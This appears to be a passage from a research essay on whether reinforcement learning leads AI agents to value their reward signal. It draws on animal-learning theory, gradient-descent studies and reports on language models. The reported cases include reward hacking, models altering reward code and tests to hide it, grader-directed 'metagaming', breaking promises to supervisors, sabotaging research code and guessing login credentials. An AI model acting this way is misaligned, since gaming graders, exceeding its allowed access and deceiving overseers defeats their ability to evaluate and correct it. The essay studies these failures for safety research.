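The 2020 work compares networks at the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the work doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking as training goes on.

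### What later studies measured

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports a direct measurement of this kind in networks that learn from images and another type of input. When both inputs shared one training objective, the stronger input quickly reduced the joint error, and the gradient reaching the image part of the network shrank early. When the researchers added a separate training signal, the image part kept learning. This fits Byrnes's view of the brain as having many small predictors. A robot with a second learning objective, such as predicting what the observer will do, could therefore keep improving its concept of the observer after it could learn nothing more from its reward.

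A network can also fail to pick up a feature because the feature is slow to learn. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the loss is much steeper in the directions that correspond to grammar than in those that correspond to meaning. Most of each update therefore goes into grammar, even when learning meaning could still reduce a large error. If the robot's network learned about the register slowly for this reason, its designers might mistake the delay for blocking. With more training, the network would catch up on the register, whereas it would learn about a truly redundant register only very slowly.

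In either kind of starvation, a feature can win without being the better predictor. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* reports that image networks often relied on a few coarse features when many finer ones would have predicted better. This matters for the robot whose observer sometimes fails to press the button, because in that case the register predicts the reward better than the task does.

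In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a case of this kind mathematically. Each input to their network was a list of 1s and −1s. The correct label depended on whether the first two numbers matched, but the third number agreed with the label on most examples, so it offered a shortcut. The network learned the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. As it did, most examples stopped producing much error, which suppressed learning of the real rule.

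When the shortcut was almost always right, the trained network misclassified nearly all the exceptions and classified nearly all the other examples correctly, even with about as much data as a network needs to learn the rule when there is no shortcut. When the shortcut failed on a fixed share of examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learned the rule too. But it still retained the shortcut, and the two features ended up in separate parts of the network.

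This differs from the linear calculation, in which even rare missed presses eventually moved all the task's value to the register. A classifier needs only to put each example on the right side of a boundary, not to predict each reward exactly, so it can get an exception right if the better feature outweighs the shortcut. If the robot's network works this way, missed presses could give the register value without removing the task's. The robot would then want both, and when the two conflicted, its behavior would depend on which desire was stronger.

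In nearly all this work, however, the network could use both features from the start, and it relied on one because that feature was stronger, more common or easier to learn. This is closer to overshadowing than to blocking. The work supports Kamin's idea that overshadowing happens when a quickly learned cue blocks a slower one, but it doesn't show that learning the task first is enough by itself to protect it.

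### Whether the order of learning matters

The researcher who doubted Turner's suggestion questioned this, based on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of very wide networks. In such a network, training changes each weight so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The direction in which each example pushes the weights therefore barely changes during training. On this view, all the network's possible hypotheses are present at the start, and a piece of evidence has much the same effect whenever it arrives. The researcher held this view with low confidence and thought it might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning.

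Turner replied that the argument proved too much. For example, an AI might come to care about diamonds, find out about its training, and set its own learning rate to zero before the next update. Later training could not then change its goal, so order matters in at least that case. This is correct, but it doesn't apply to an AI that keeps learning.

A better reply is that the tangent kernel fixes only the direction of each example's weight update. The size also depends on the prediction error, which shrinks as the network learns to predict the outcome from other features. *Gradient Starvation* derives its main theorem for networks in the tangent-kernel regime. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network in this regime learns a misleading feature faster than the intended one early in training. The Rescorla-Wagner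 rule also produces blocking, even though it is linear.

The objection is stronger when training keeps returning to the same data. Suppose a linear learner is trained first on the task alone with a reward of 1, and then on the task and the register together with the same reward. It ends with a value of 1 for the task and 0 for the register. In the opposite order, both values first reach 0.5, and the trials with the task alone then raise the task's value to 1 and leave the register's at 0.5. But the learner now predicts a reward of 1.5 when both are present, so if the two kinds of trial keep alternating, its values also end at 1 and 0.

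If every trial includes both the task and the register, no later error corrects how credit is split between them, so the split depends on which had a head start. A language model is first trained on a large, varied collection of text, which may contain examples that separate almost any two ideas. An agent in reinforcement learning produces its own experience, so if it never tampers with its register, it never has a trial in which one appears without the other. This somewhat supports the researcher's guess that order matters more in reinforcement learning.

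Real networks also change their features as they learn, which gives early training another way to have a lasting effect. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks on a task with many irrelevant inputs. On the hardest examples, accuracy was about 50%, the level of chance, with every optimizer they tried. When they fixed the weights attached to the irrelevant inputs before training, accuracy rose to 68–71% with the three optimizers they tested. Removing the same inputs after training made almost no difference.

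The irrelevant inputs predicted nothing, so this wasn't blocking. But it shows that removing a competitor after training doesn't always reveal a hidden ability, even though extinguishing the first cue revealed a hidden response in Blaisdell's rats. Zhang and Liu note that the information might still have been in the network in a form its output layer didn't use.

### Agents that learn one goal after another

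*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the closest test of whether learning a feature first gives it an advantage. Agents saw small mazes as images and moved through them to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others did the same and then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

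The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. They could also estimate how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it, such as all the red objects or all the crosses.

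When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that had learned to seek a black cross and then trained on a red cross would learn little about red, because it could already find the goal by its shape. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young modelled these results with a few hidden quantities that change during training, an approach partly inspired by Rescorla's work on animals. Their model predicts both blocking and overshadowing.

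They also mention that networks can become less able to learn new things after long training. That might slow all learning in the second stage, but it wouldn't explain why a shared feature makes a difference. The results are therefore good evidence that a head start can protect a goal in reinforcement learning, at least in small networks and simple mazes. They are weaker evidence about reward itself, because red and cross-shaped are both properties of an object in the maze, and the agents could not see a button or a register.

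### Blocking within a single text

A language model can also learn without changing its weights, from the text it is currently reading. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, asked whether this kind of learning shows blocking. A transformer retrieves information from earlier in a text through a process called attention. One family of designs, linear attention, does this by keeping a running memory, *S*, in which each new item is stored as a value, *v*, filed under a key, *k*. The simplest version adds every new pair to the memory. A version called DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for the key, and stores only the difference:

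S_new = S + βkᵀ(v − kS)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule if the key stands for the cues, the value for the outcome and the memory for the associative strengths. The fraction of learning that blocking prevents also follows the formula given earlier. In Qiao's simulation of the equations, blocking prevented 94% of the learning about the added cue, and 67% when the representation of the two cues together was no longer the sum of their separate representations. The simplest version of linear attention, which has no error term, showed no blocking.

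These figures follow from the algebra, so they don't measure what a model does after training. Qiao therefore trained small models with one or two layers to remember pairs of items, then tested them on a blocking procedure that was not part of their training. The blocking index, which would be 1 if blocking were complete, was only 0.08 in single-layer DeltaNet models, compared with 0.002 in models that used simple addition. A second test, which mixed the blocked cue with another trained cue, gave 0.10 for DeltaNet and 0.02 for simple addition. Both tests found much less blocking than the equations alone would suggest. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, since the first test compares only the direction of the model's output, while associative strength is a size.

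Softmax attention, the standard kind in transformers, showed no blocking in the simulation and practically none after training. It doesn't correspond exactly to any of the animal-learning rules. A model that uses it can apparently learn about a redundant cue about as well as a new one. So a model that reads about its grader halfway through a task may learn about the grader even if it could already predict its score.

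However, that result concerns what the model learns while reading a text, which it loses when the text ends. Qiao emphasises that the match with animal learning doesn't cover the slow changes that gradient descent makes to the weights. A model with softmax attention could show no blocking when it reads a text but strong gradient starvation during training. Since training shapes the goals a model tends to have across all its conversations, the absence of blocking in softmax attention isn't evidence against the finders-keepers argument.

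### A prompt that takes the credit

A better parallel involves changes to the weights. Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and the model may pick up unwanted traits along with the intended ones. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that they could limit this by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the unwanted trait during training, then removing it for testing.

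In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated questions. But if the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, while still often using capitals. If they began with a prompt about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

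Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. The logistic formula shows how this could work. Suppose the probability that a model starts its answer in Spanish is 1% without the prompt and 99% with it. The prompt then reduces the error on that first choice from 0.99 to 0.01, so training does little to make Spanish more likely in general. The prompt contains no request for capitals, so the error from the missing capitals remains, and the model learns to use them.

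A prompt has this effect only if it accounts for the trait. Some of the models learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, became more hostile and deceptive in unrelated conversations. A prompt that described the hidden flaws in the code largely prevented this side effect, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the flaws did not.

In these experiments the model had already learned what "Spanish" meant, whereas Kamin's rats had to learn that the noise predicted a shock. Tan and colleagues came closer to his procedure with a two-stage experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained the model to answer in capitals when the system prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish with one of those two prompts, and tested it with a neutral prompt.

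"You are Bob" reduced the spread of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" also reduced the spread of capitals, but less than the direct instruction did. The Bob result is hard to explain unless the association learned in the first stage mattered, since the name has no other obvious connection with Spanish. The weaker effect for Alice suggests that a learned association doesn't always predict an outcome well enough to fully prevent other cues from becoming linked to it, even when training was designed to create that association.

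### Leaks, and a version without the prompt

Tan and colleagues found that the hostile behaviour could return when a later system prompt merely mentioned the security of the model's code. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues found that a model trained with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sometimes misbehaved when told that it was *not* malicious or evil, or when a prompt used some of the same words harmlessly. Earlier that year, Riché and Niels Warncke had argued that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits the developers wanted to keep. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from testing the model in a situation unlike its training.

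Riché and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. They first trained one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait. They kept it attached and fixed while they trained a second adapter on examples that showed both wanted and unwanted traits, so the second had a smaller error to correct from the beginning. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

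Across nine set-ups and five families of models, the simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, and tests for new triggers found none, but it also weakened the wanted traits. More complicated versions preserved more of the wanted traits but left some triggers. The average advantage over prompts is uncertain because the results varied widely. An adapter with random weights gave almost no protection, so attaching something extra isn't enough. An adapter for an unrelated trait gave some protection, which suggests that part of the effect may come from the change in circumstances between training and testing.

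Adapters can also keep a model from learning a behavior when prompts can't. In one set-up, the model was trained on French answers written in a cipher that it couldn't write on request. A prompt asking for the cipher didn't stop the model from learning it. With an adapter that could already produce the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training included no ordinary French.

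These experiments resemble blocking in that an existing predictor reduces the error and so limits what the rest of the network learns. But inoculation protects whatever traits the model had before fine-tuning, and the developers then remove the prompt or adapter that reduced the error. In the finders-keepers argument, the task concept reduces the error and has to stay, and the robot must keep activating it whenever a reward arrives, without a developer to insert it.

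The measured outcomes also differ, since speaking Spanish is a behaviour that a model can start or stop without any change in its goals. Tan and colleagues also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can change what the model tries, so that it gets rewards for actions it wouldn't otherwise have taken. The method can still help there. Riché and colleagues cite a study in which it reduced the broader misbehaviour that followed cheating by 75–90%. But its success depends on whether the smaller error outweighs the larger number of bad attempts.

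### When the first goal is the wrong one

A mechanism that protects whatever first predicts reward will protect it even if it is the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which Brown and Young define as competently pursuing an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training.

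During training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predicted the reward equally well. Running right is probably easier to learn, and once an agent did it reliably, there was little error left to teach it about the coin. Proponents of the finders-keepers argument hope that agents will likewise have little error to teach them about the register. Langosco and colleagues made the agents more likely to fetch the coin by placing it at random in a small share of the training levels, which produced some errors that those agents could correct only by learning about the coin.

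The cleaning robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose it trains in a home where everything on the floor is rubbish, and first learns to value having objects in the bin. Later it learns to recognise rubbish, but its predictions already match the reward, so that concept gains little value. The robot then moves to a home with toys on the floor and throws them away. Its early goal has kept it from coming to value the register, as Byrnes hoped, but for the same reason it has not learned the goal its designers wanted.

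Retraining may not remove the first goal either. Brown and Young found that values from the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second goal shared no features with the first. In their mazes, the first goal never appeared during the second stage, so the agent couldn't learn that reaching it brought no reward. To make the robot stop wanting toys in the bin, its designers would have to let it put toys there without reward, not just reward it for something new.

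In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as opposite errors in a learning process that gradually sculpts an agent's desires to fit its reward function. With too little sculpting, the agent keeps an early desire that its designers would have wanted to correct. With too much, its desires also come to fit the reward function's mistakes, and it may force people to give it good ratings or seize the reward signal. Byrnes thinks it would be too crude to switch off all such learning on a particular day, although stopping the sculpting at the right time is an obvious solution.

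One of his reasons is that the right time may never come. Byrnes doubts that the goal designers intend is always simpler than the one that fits the reward exactly, so an agent may not learn the intended goal first. An agent that should learn not to mislead people may first learn not to get *caught* misleading them, because people show annoyance only when they notice. This threatens the second premise of the finders-keepers argument more directly than any failure of blocking does. If the robot's first good predictor of reward is "the observer saw me put rubbish in the bin", a head start protects a goal that already includes the observer.

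Byrnes also points out that an agent's desires are harder to predict if they stop changing early. Designers can study the reward function to see where following it all the way would lead, but desires that stop partway depend on what the agent happened to learn first, perhaps even on the random numbers at the start of training. He considers this a minor danger compared with the agent later having to apply an old desire to situations its training never covered. A robot that values "rubbish in the bin" might have to decide whether an antique with a broken leg is rubbish, and its reward would no longer correct it.

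He sees more promise in updating desires only in some situations, and he suspects that human compassion works this way. On his account, people learn what others feel mainly when someone is physically present, and that learning pauses when nobody is. They can then care about distant people without gradually learning that harming them has no unpleasant consequences. The robot's designers might similarly let rewards change its desires only on days when an inspector checks the floor in person. Sneezes and missed presses on other days would then not move value to the register, and an inspector who found toys in the bin could still correct the first goal. But the designers would have to keep the robot from influencing the inspector, because the inspector's verdict would now be the part of the reward channel most worth controlling.

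## Whether reinforcement learning makes reward a goal of language models

The cleaning robot kept a value for each concept and used those values to choose between plans, but a language model may have no such values. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, so it is less clear what a head start could protect.

### What the update changes

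A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In the notation of *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a model with weights θ is a policy π that reads a prompt *x* and writes a response *y*. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

The developers want to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y | x)r(y) over all possible responses. There are far too many responses to add up. But the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, so the slope of the average reward is itself an average, taken over responses that the model writes:

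slope of the average reward = average of r(y)∇log π(y | x)

The developers can therefore estimate it from a few samples. Subtracting a baseline *b* from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, and it makes the estimate less noisy. After each response, the weights change by

Δθ = η(r − b)∇log π(y | x)

The term r − b is the advantage. The update makes every token of the response more likely in that context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

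This formula has no term for concepts or for the model's goals. When Byrnes's demon raises the value of rubbish in the bin, the robot's planner can use that value in any later plan. A policy-gradient update instead changes whichever weights affect the probability of the text the model just wrote. The model's goals in other situations depend on how those changes generalise.

When a model reasons before answering, its written reasoning is part of *y*. If the model writes that the grader will probably check unusual inputs, and its answer then earns more reward than the baseline, the update makes that sentence more likely too. Turner withdrew his general claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but the claim is close to literally true for written reasoning.

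A thought doesn't gain just by being there, though. Suppose a single logit controls whether the model writes a certain thought about the grader, and it does so in a fraction *p* of its responses. Averaged over all its responses, the logit changes by

η p(1 − p)(average reward with the thought − average reward without it)

If the thought makes no difference to the score, its logit does not change on average. This case is the policy-gradient version of the premise that knowing about the reward channel brings no extra reward. But if 10% of responses contain the thought, and they average 0.85 while the rest average 0.80, the logit rises by 0.0045η per response on average and keeps rising as long as the thought raises the score. The formula also shows why an exploit that the model almost never tries stays rare. If *p* is one in a million, the average change is tiny even when the exploit would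 score far higher than honest work.

### When every answer scores the same

The baseline plays the same role as the robot's prediction. In PPO, it usually comes from a second network that learns to predict the reward. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the baseline is the average score of those answers. Each answer's advantage is its score minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

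If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. When the model succeeds with probability *p* and writes *G* independent answers, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate | Chance that all 8 answers score the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

The rule "no surprise, no learning" therefore still holds in GRPO. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for its final outcomes got no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps. Its true score barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.714, while the same starting model reached 0.871 when an exact check of its process determined the reward.

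This protection differs from blocking because the baseline isn't tied to any concept. Kamin's noise blocked learning about the light because the rat had already learned that the noise predicted a shock. A group's average reward reflects only how well the model currently performs. A model that reliably solves problems for the user's sake and one that reliably solves them to please the grader would both receive advantages of zero, so GRPO would preserve either motive. It would protect the task as a goal only if the task was already the model's motive when it became reliable.

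As the model improves, surprises also become rarer but not smaller. If seven of eight answers pass, the failure has an advantage of −2.65 and each success has 0.38. In an evenly split group, the advantages are 1 and −1. So when a grader wrongly fails one answer in a group of eight and passes the rest, the update penalizes that answer heavily.

Groups with identical scores waste computing power, so developers try to avoid them. They can choose prompts that the model solves about half the time, or discard those groups and sample more, as a GRPO variant called DAPO does. Either way, training continues to produce prediction errors. Finders-keepers protected the robot best once its performance had levelled off, and a model that is given harder problems as it masters the old ones never reaches that point.

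Discarding uniform groups also raises the share of groups that teach the model only about the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model always solves 900 of its 1,000 training problems and solves the other 100 half the time, but the grader wrongly fails 1% of its answers to the 900. About 70 of the 900 groups contain a mistaken failure and survive the filter, along with about 99 of the other 100. About four in ten of the surviving groups then teach the model only about the grader's mistakes. Random mistakes push the model in no consistent direction, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as the grader failing answers in an unusual style, the model can learn to avoid them, and thinking about the grader would help it do so.

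### Knowing about graders before training on reward

Finders-keepers assumes that the agent came to value the task before it had any concept of the reward channel. A language model doesn't meet this condition as stated, because before reinforcement learning begins it has already been trained on textbooks about reinforcement learning, discussions of cheating and a lot of code that tests other code.

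In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports using another model to flag training transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader or reward that its prompt had not mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, the other model flagged most of the longer episodes of agentic coding, in which Mythos 5.1 works on a program over many steps. That rate changed little during training. In environments concerned with alignment and helpfulness, the rate was about 5% by the end of training.

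The measurement shows only what the model thinks about, and a model can expect a grader without caring about its verdict. Anthropic notes that most of the flagged episodes probably involve no attempt to exploit the grader. The habit of thinking about graders also may not have come entirely from ordinary human writing, since the training data included text generated by other models, which may have reasoned about graders themselves. The order in which the model learned about things therefore counts against finders-keepers, but the order in which it came to value them remains open.

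Early knowledge still matters because it lets a model think about graders from the first update, whereas the robot could spend years cleaning before it formed the idea of a register. A model that already writes about graders in half its responses has a *p* of 0.5, the value at which the formula for the average change gives the fastest learning. If those thoughts help even slightly, training can strengthen them while the model is still learning the task.

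In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner wrote that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze". He also mentioned a difficulty with broad training. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills only in its own setting, but both tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward. His earlier point about selection still applies, since training favours doing the tasks as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

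The robot example shows how much the breadth of training could matter. Suppose the robot values cleaning at 1 and the button press at 0. The observer then teaches it ten more chores, pressing the same button for each, and the robot has the press in mind whenever it works. Each early surprise in a new chore raises the value of both that chore and the press, so the press gains value from all ten. Cleaning and the press together now predict too much reward, so the value of cleaning falls. If the robot keeps practising all eleven chores, the linear rule ends with the press at 0.83 and every chore, including cleaning, at 0.17. With only one new chore, the press would end at 0.33 and cleaning at 0.67.

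Learning to value one task first is thus weak protection against a proxy that is useful in many. The protection would be stronger if the robot learned to value every chore before it noticed the button, but a language model meets new tasks throughout training and already knows about graders. Timing and salience could still favour the tasks, as they did for the can and the press.

### Whether small exploits spread to the reward channel

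A model that tampers with a test so that its faulty program passes may have passing the test as a goal in itself, or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Or it may be repeating a kind of action that scored well before, without considering reward.

Some exploits look like habits, which a model can learn without representing a grader. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that answered questions about charts and were rewarded only for the format of their answers. In one case reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, and some models settled on fixed templates whatever the input. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model trained against a flawed check learned to cite eight features to explain a decision that depended on three, because a longer list almost always includes the features that matter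 and the check didn't penalise padding.

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such habits could lead to tampering with the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, at first through an easily discovered trick, flattery about a user's political views, and later through more sophisticated and blatant cheating, such as falsifying a checklist. They then tested it in a setting where it could alter the code that computed its reward, which it had never done in training. It altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those 45 it also changed tests that would have revealed the alteration. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never altered the code in 100,000 trials, whereas at the first model's rate it would have done so about 137 times.

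The comparison shows that the earlier exploits made tampering more likely, though the rate was still only about 0.14%. It doesn't show that the model had come to value reward. The last task resembled the earlier ones, so a tendency to alter any file that prevents a good result would explain the 45 cases just as well.

Another Anthropic team, led by Monte MacDiarmid, studied realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in unrelated tests at about the same time. In one test, it tried to sabotage research code 12% of the time.

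In this study, inoculation prompting, which meant using a prompt that approved of the cheating, removed 75–90% of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated and still received the reward. If earning reward by cheating simply made reward more valuable to the model, the prompt shouldn't have changed much. The spread of misbehaviour seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the model's character. This is evidence against a simple account in which reward gains value whenever it arrives. It is not evidence against the idea that the models trained with and without the prompt had both become somewhat more interested in reward, because measuring sabotage is different from measuring pursuit of reward.

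A model can even learn to cheat from answers that contain no cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner used a prompt that encouraged a model to exploit the tests in coding problems. They removed every answer that exploited the tests and trained the model to imitate the rest, without the prompt. The model then cheated more than before. The remaining answers came with more reasoning about the tests than usual, and the model learned that reasoning along with the solutions.

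This result fits Turner's theory better than Byrnes's. Every answer in the training data completed the task, so if credit depended only on outcomes, the task should have received it. The experiment used supervised imitation, which has no reward or advantage, so it doesn't test blocking. But a policy-gradient update, like imitation, raises the probability of whatever reasoning accompanies a successful answer. Even with a perfect grader, a model could learn to think about graders if those thoughts often came before its successes.

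One case from ordinary development is the training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that a few graphical-interface tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it login details, and so rewarded guessing. In new tests without that history, every recent Claude model tried to guess the details in all of its attempts, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps in about 20% of them. In a wider set of unfamiliar tasks, it exploited some flaw about 15% of the time. Since all the models guessed, comparing them can't show how much this training run contributed. Guessing a password is also a way to finish the user's task, so the models may have been pursuing the task with too little restraint, with no special interest in reward.

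On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of training episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. Where Anthropic could compare recent models on the same tasks, it flagged attempts in 20–28% of episodes for each model. If a failed attempt doesn't change the model's reward, policy-gradient updates don't train the model to stop trying.

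### A growing interest in graders

The most detailed record of how such thoughts develop comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. During this training, metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and ability, and the model searched its environment for a grader more often.

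Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also wasn't being rewarded for much cheating, since successful exploits remained very rare across its training environments. The formula for written thoughts would predict such an increase if guessing what a grader checks also helps a model do honest work. For example, a programmer who asks which unusual inputs the tests will include tends to write a better program.

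After this stage, OpenAI gave o3 safety training. In the test with falsified records, metagaming then fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers could not tell whether metagaming fell so much in the first test because the model had changed its reasons or because it had stopped writing them down.

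In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about a grader affect its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, for example, OpenAI's graders preferred one way of writing a loop and its users preferred another. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. If each copy then wrote loops the way its own grader preferred, the grader had more influence than the users.

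The opposing preference was necessary because in early trials, when the researchers described what only one party wanted, the models inferred that everybody else wanted it too. The researchers also checked the method on three models, one trained to please a grader, one users and one OpenAI's leaders. In short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time, but in three other settings the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

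They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different points in the same stretch of training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European law. The balance between these other parties changed much less when they were in conflict in the documents, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general. But the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four tests that the researchers examined most closely.

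They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Most of the effect thus came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which nearly stopped the lying. The result is less alarming because the documents did not turn an honest model into a liar. But it is also stronger evidence of reward-seeking, since a belief about the grader overcame a strong existing habit even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leaders preferred task completion.

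Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model shifted towards the grader's preference when choosing between two ways of building a list. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the shift was 33 percentage points before the training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the exploits the models had learned, so a habit of tampering with tests can't account for the change.

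This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader rewards, in the sense that its choices follow its beliefs about the grader. It comes from one training run and two models trained to cheat, mostly on short programming tasks. It is also little help in working out the order in which goals form, because o3 knew about graders before the run began, and the early checkpoint already slightly favoured what they reward.

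### An end, a means or a habit

The late o3 checkpoint that gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one was responding to a hint about its score. The forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes more tests of this kind, in which the late checkpoint followed such hints more often than the early one or the finished o3. It worked out a hint written in a deliberately obscure programming language. It sometimes followed hints even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it decided that the threat of review was a bluff.

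A narrow habit is unlikely to survive so many changes of wording and format. Confusion is also a poor explanation for behaviour that the instructions forbid. But the tests don't show whether the model wanted a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else. One reader argued that such open exploitation suggests the model wanted the score for its own sake, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid revealing itself over something so trivial. The post's author replied that this stage of training had not penalised the model for looking misaligned, and that the model might correctly expect developers to release it anyway. A model that had once sought high scores for some further purpose might also have come to seek them without thinking about that purpose each time.

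The reply is convincing, and it makes the distinction hard to test by watching behaviour during training. But finders-keepers depends on the distinction, because a model that seeks reward as a means still has some other goal, which may be its first one. The register would then have become useful to the model without gaining value of its own, much as money is useful to someone who wants to buy food. If the model could reach its goal without the register, it would lose interest in the register.

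A language model may also represent a grader that its written reasoning never mentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model than Mythos 5.1, reports that this happened in some coding environments. Anthropic detected it with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. Usually the model seemed only to expect grading. Less often, it seemed to consider how to exploit the grader. Both became more common during training, mainly in environments where another model judged the style and conduct of the work. Anthropic studied a different version of Mythos 5 from the one it released, so the trend may not match the final model's exactly.

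The researchers then suppressed these internal representations and, for comparison, an unrelated direction. Suppressing the representations lowered the model's reward, so they had some effect on its behavior, but its programs changed little. The model mostly did less of three things that seemed designed to impress a judge, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. The representations were also much weaker in transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model.

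Mythos 5 may therefore have learned to present its work in a certain way when it detects a grader, which is something between a habit and a goal. Unlike a fixed template, this behavior depends on a representation of the grader. But it involves no plan to obtain reward in other ways, and it fades when the setting stops looking like training. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the showy phrases became rarer, although awareness of the grader fell only slightly. Other features of the prompts must therefore trigger the phrases too.

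### The missing experiment

None of these studies first trained a model to pursue a task and then gave it access to the reward channel while learning continued. Denison and colleagues came close with their comparison model, which had learned to be helpful before it could alter its reward code and didn't alter it when it could. But they didn't train it further, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have come to value the reward channel. Their main model had instead learned to exploit its graders first.

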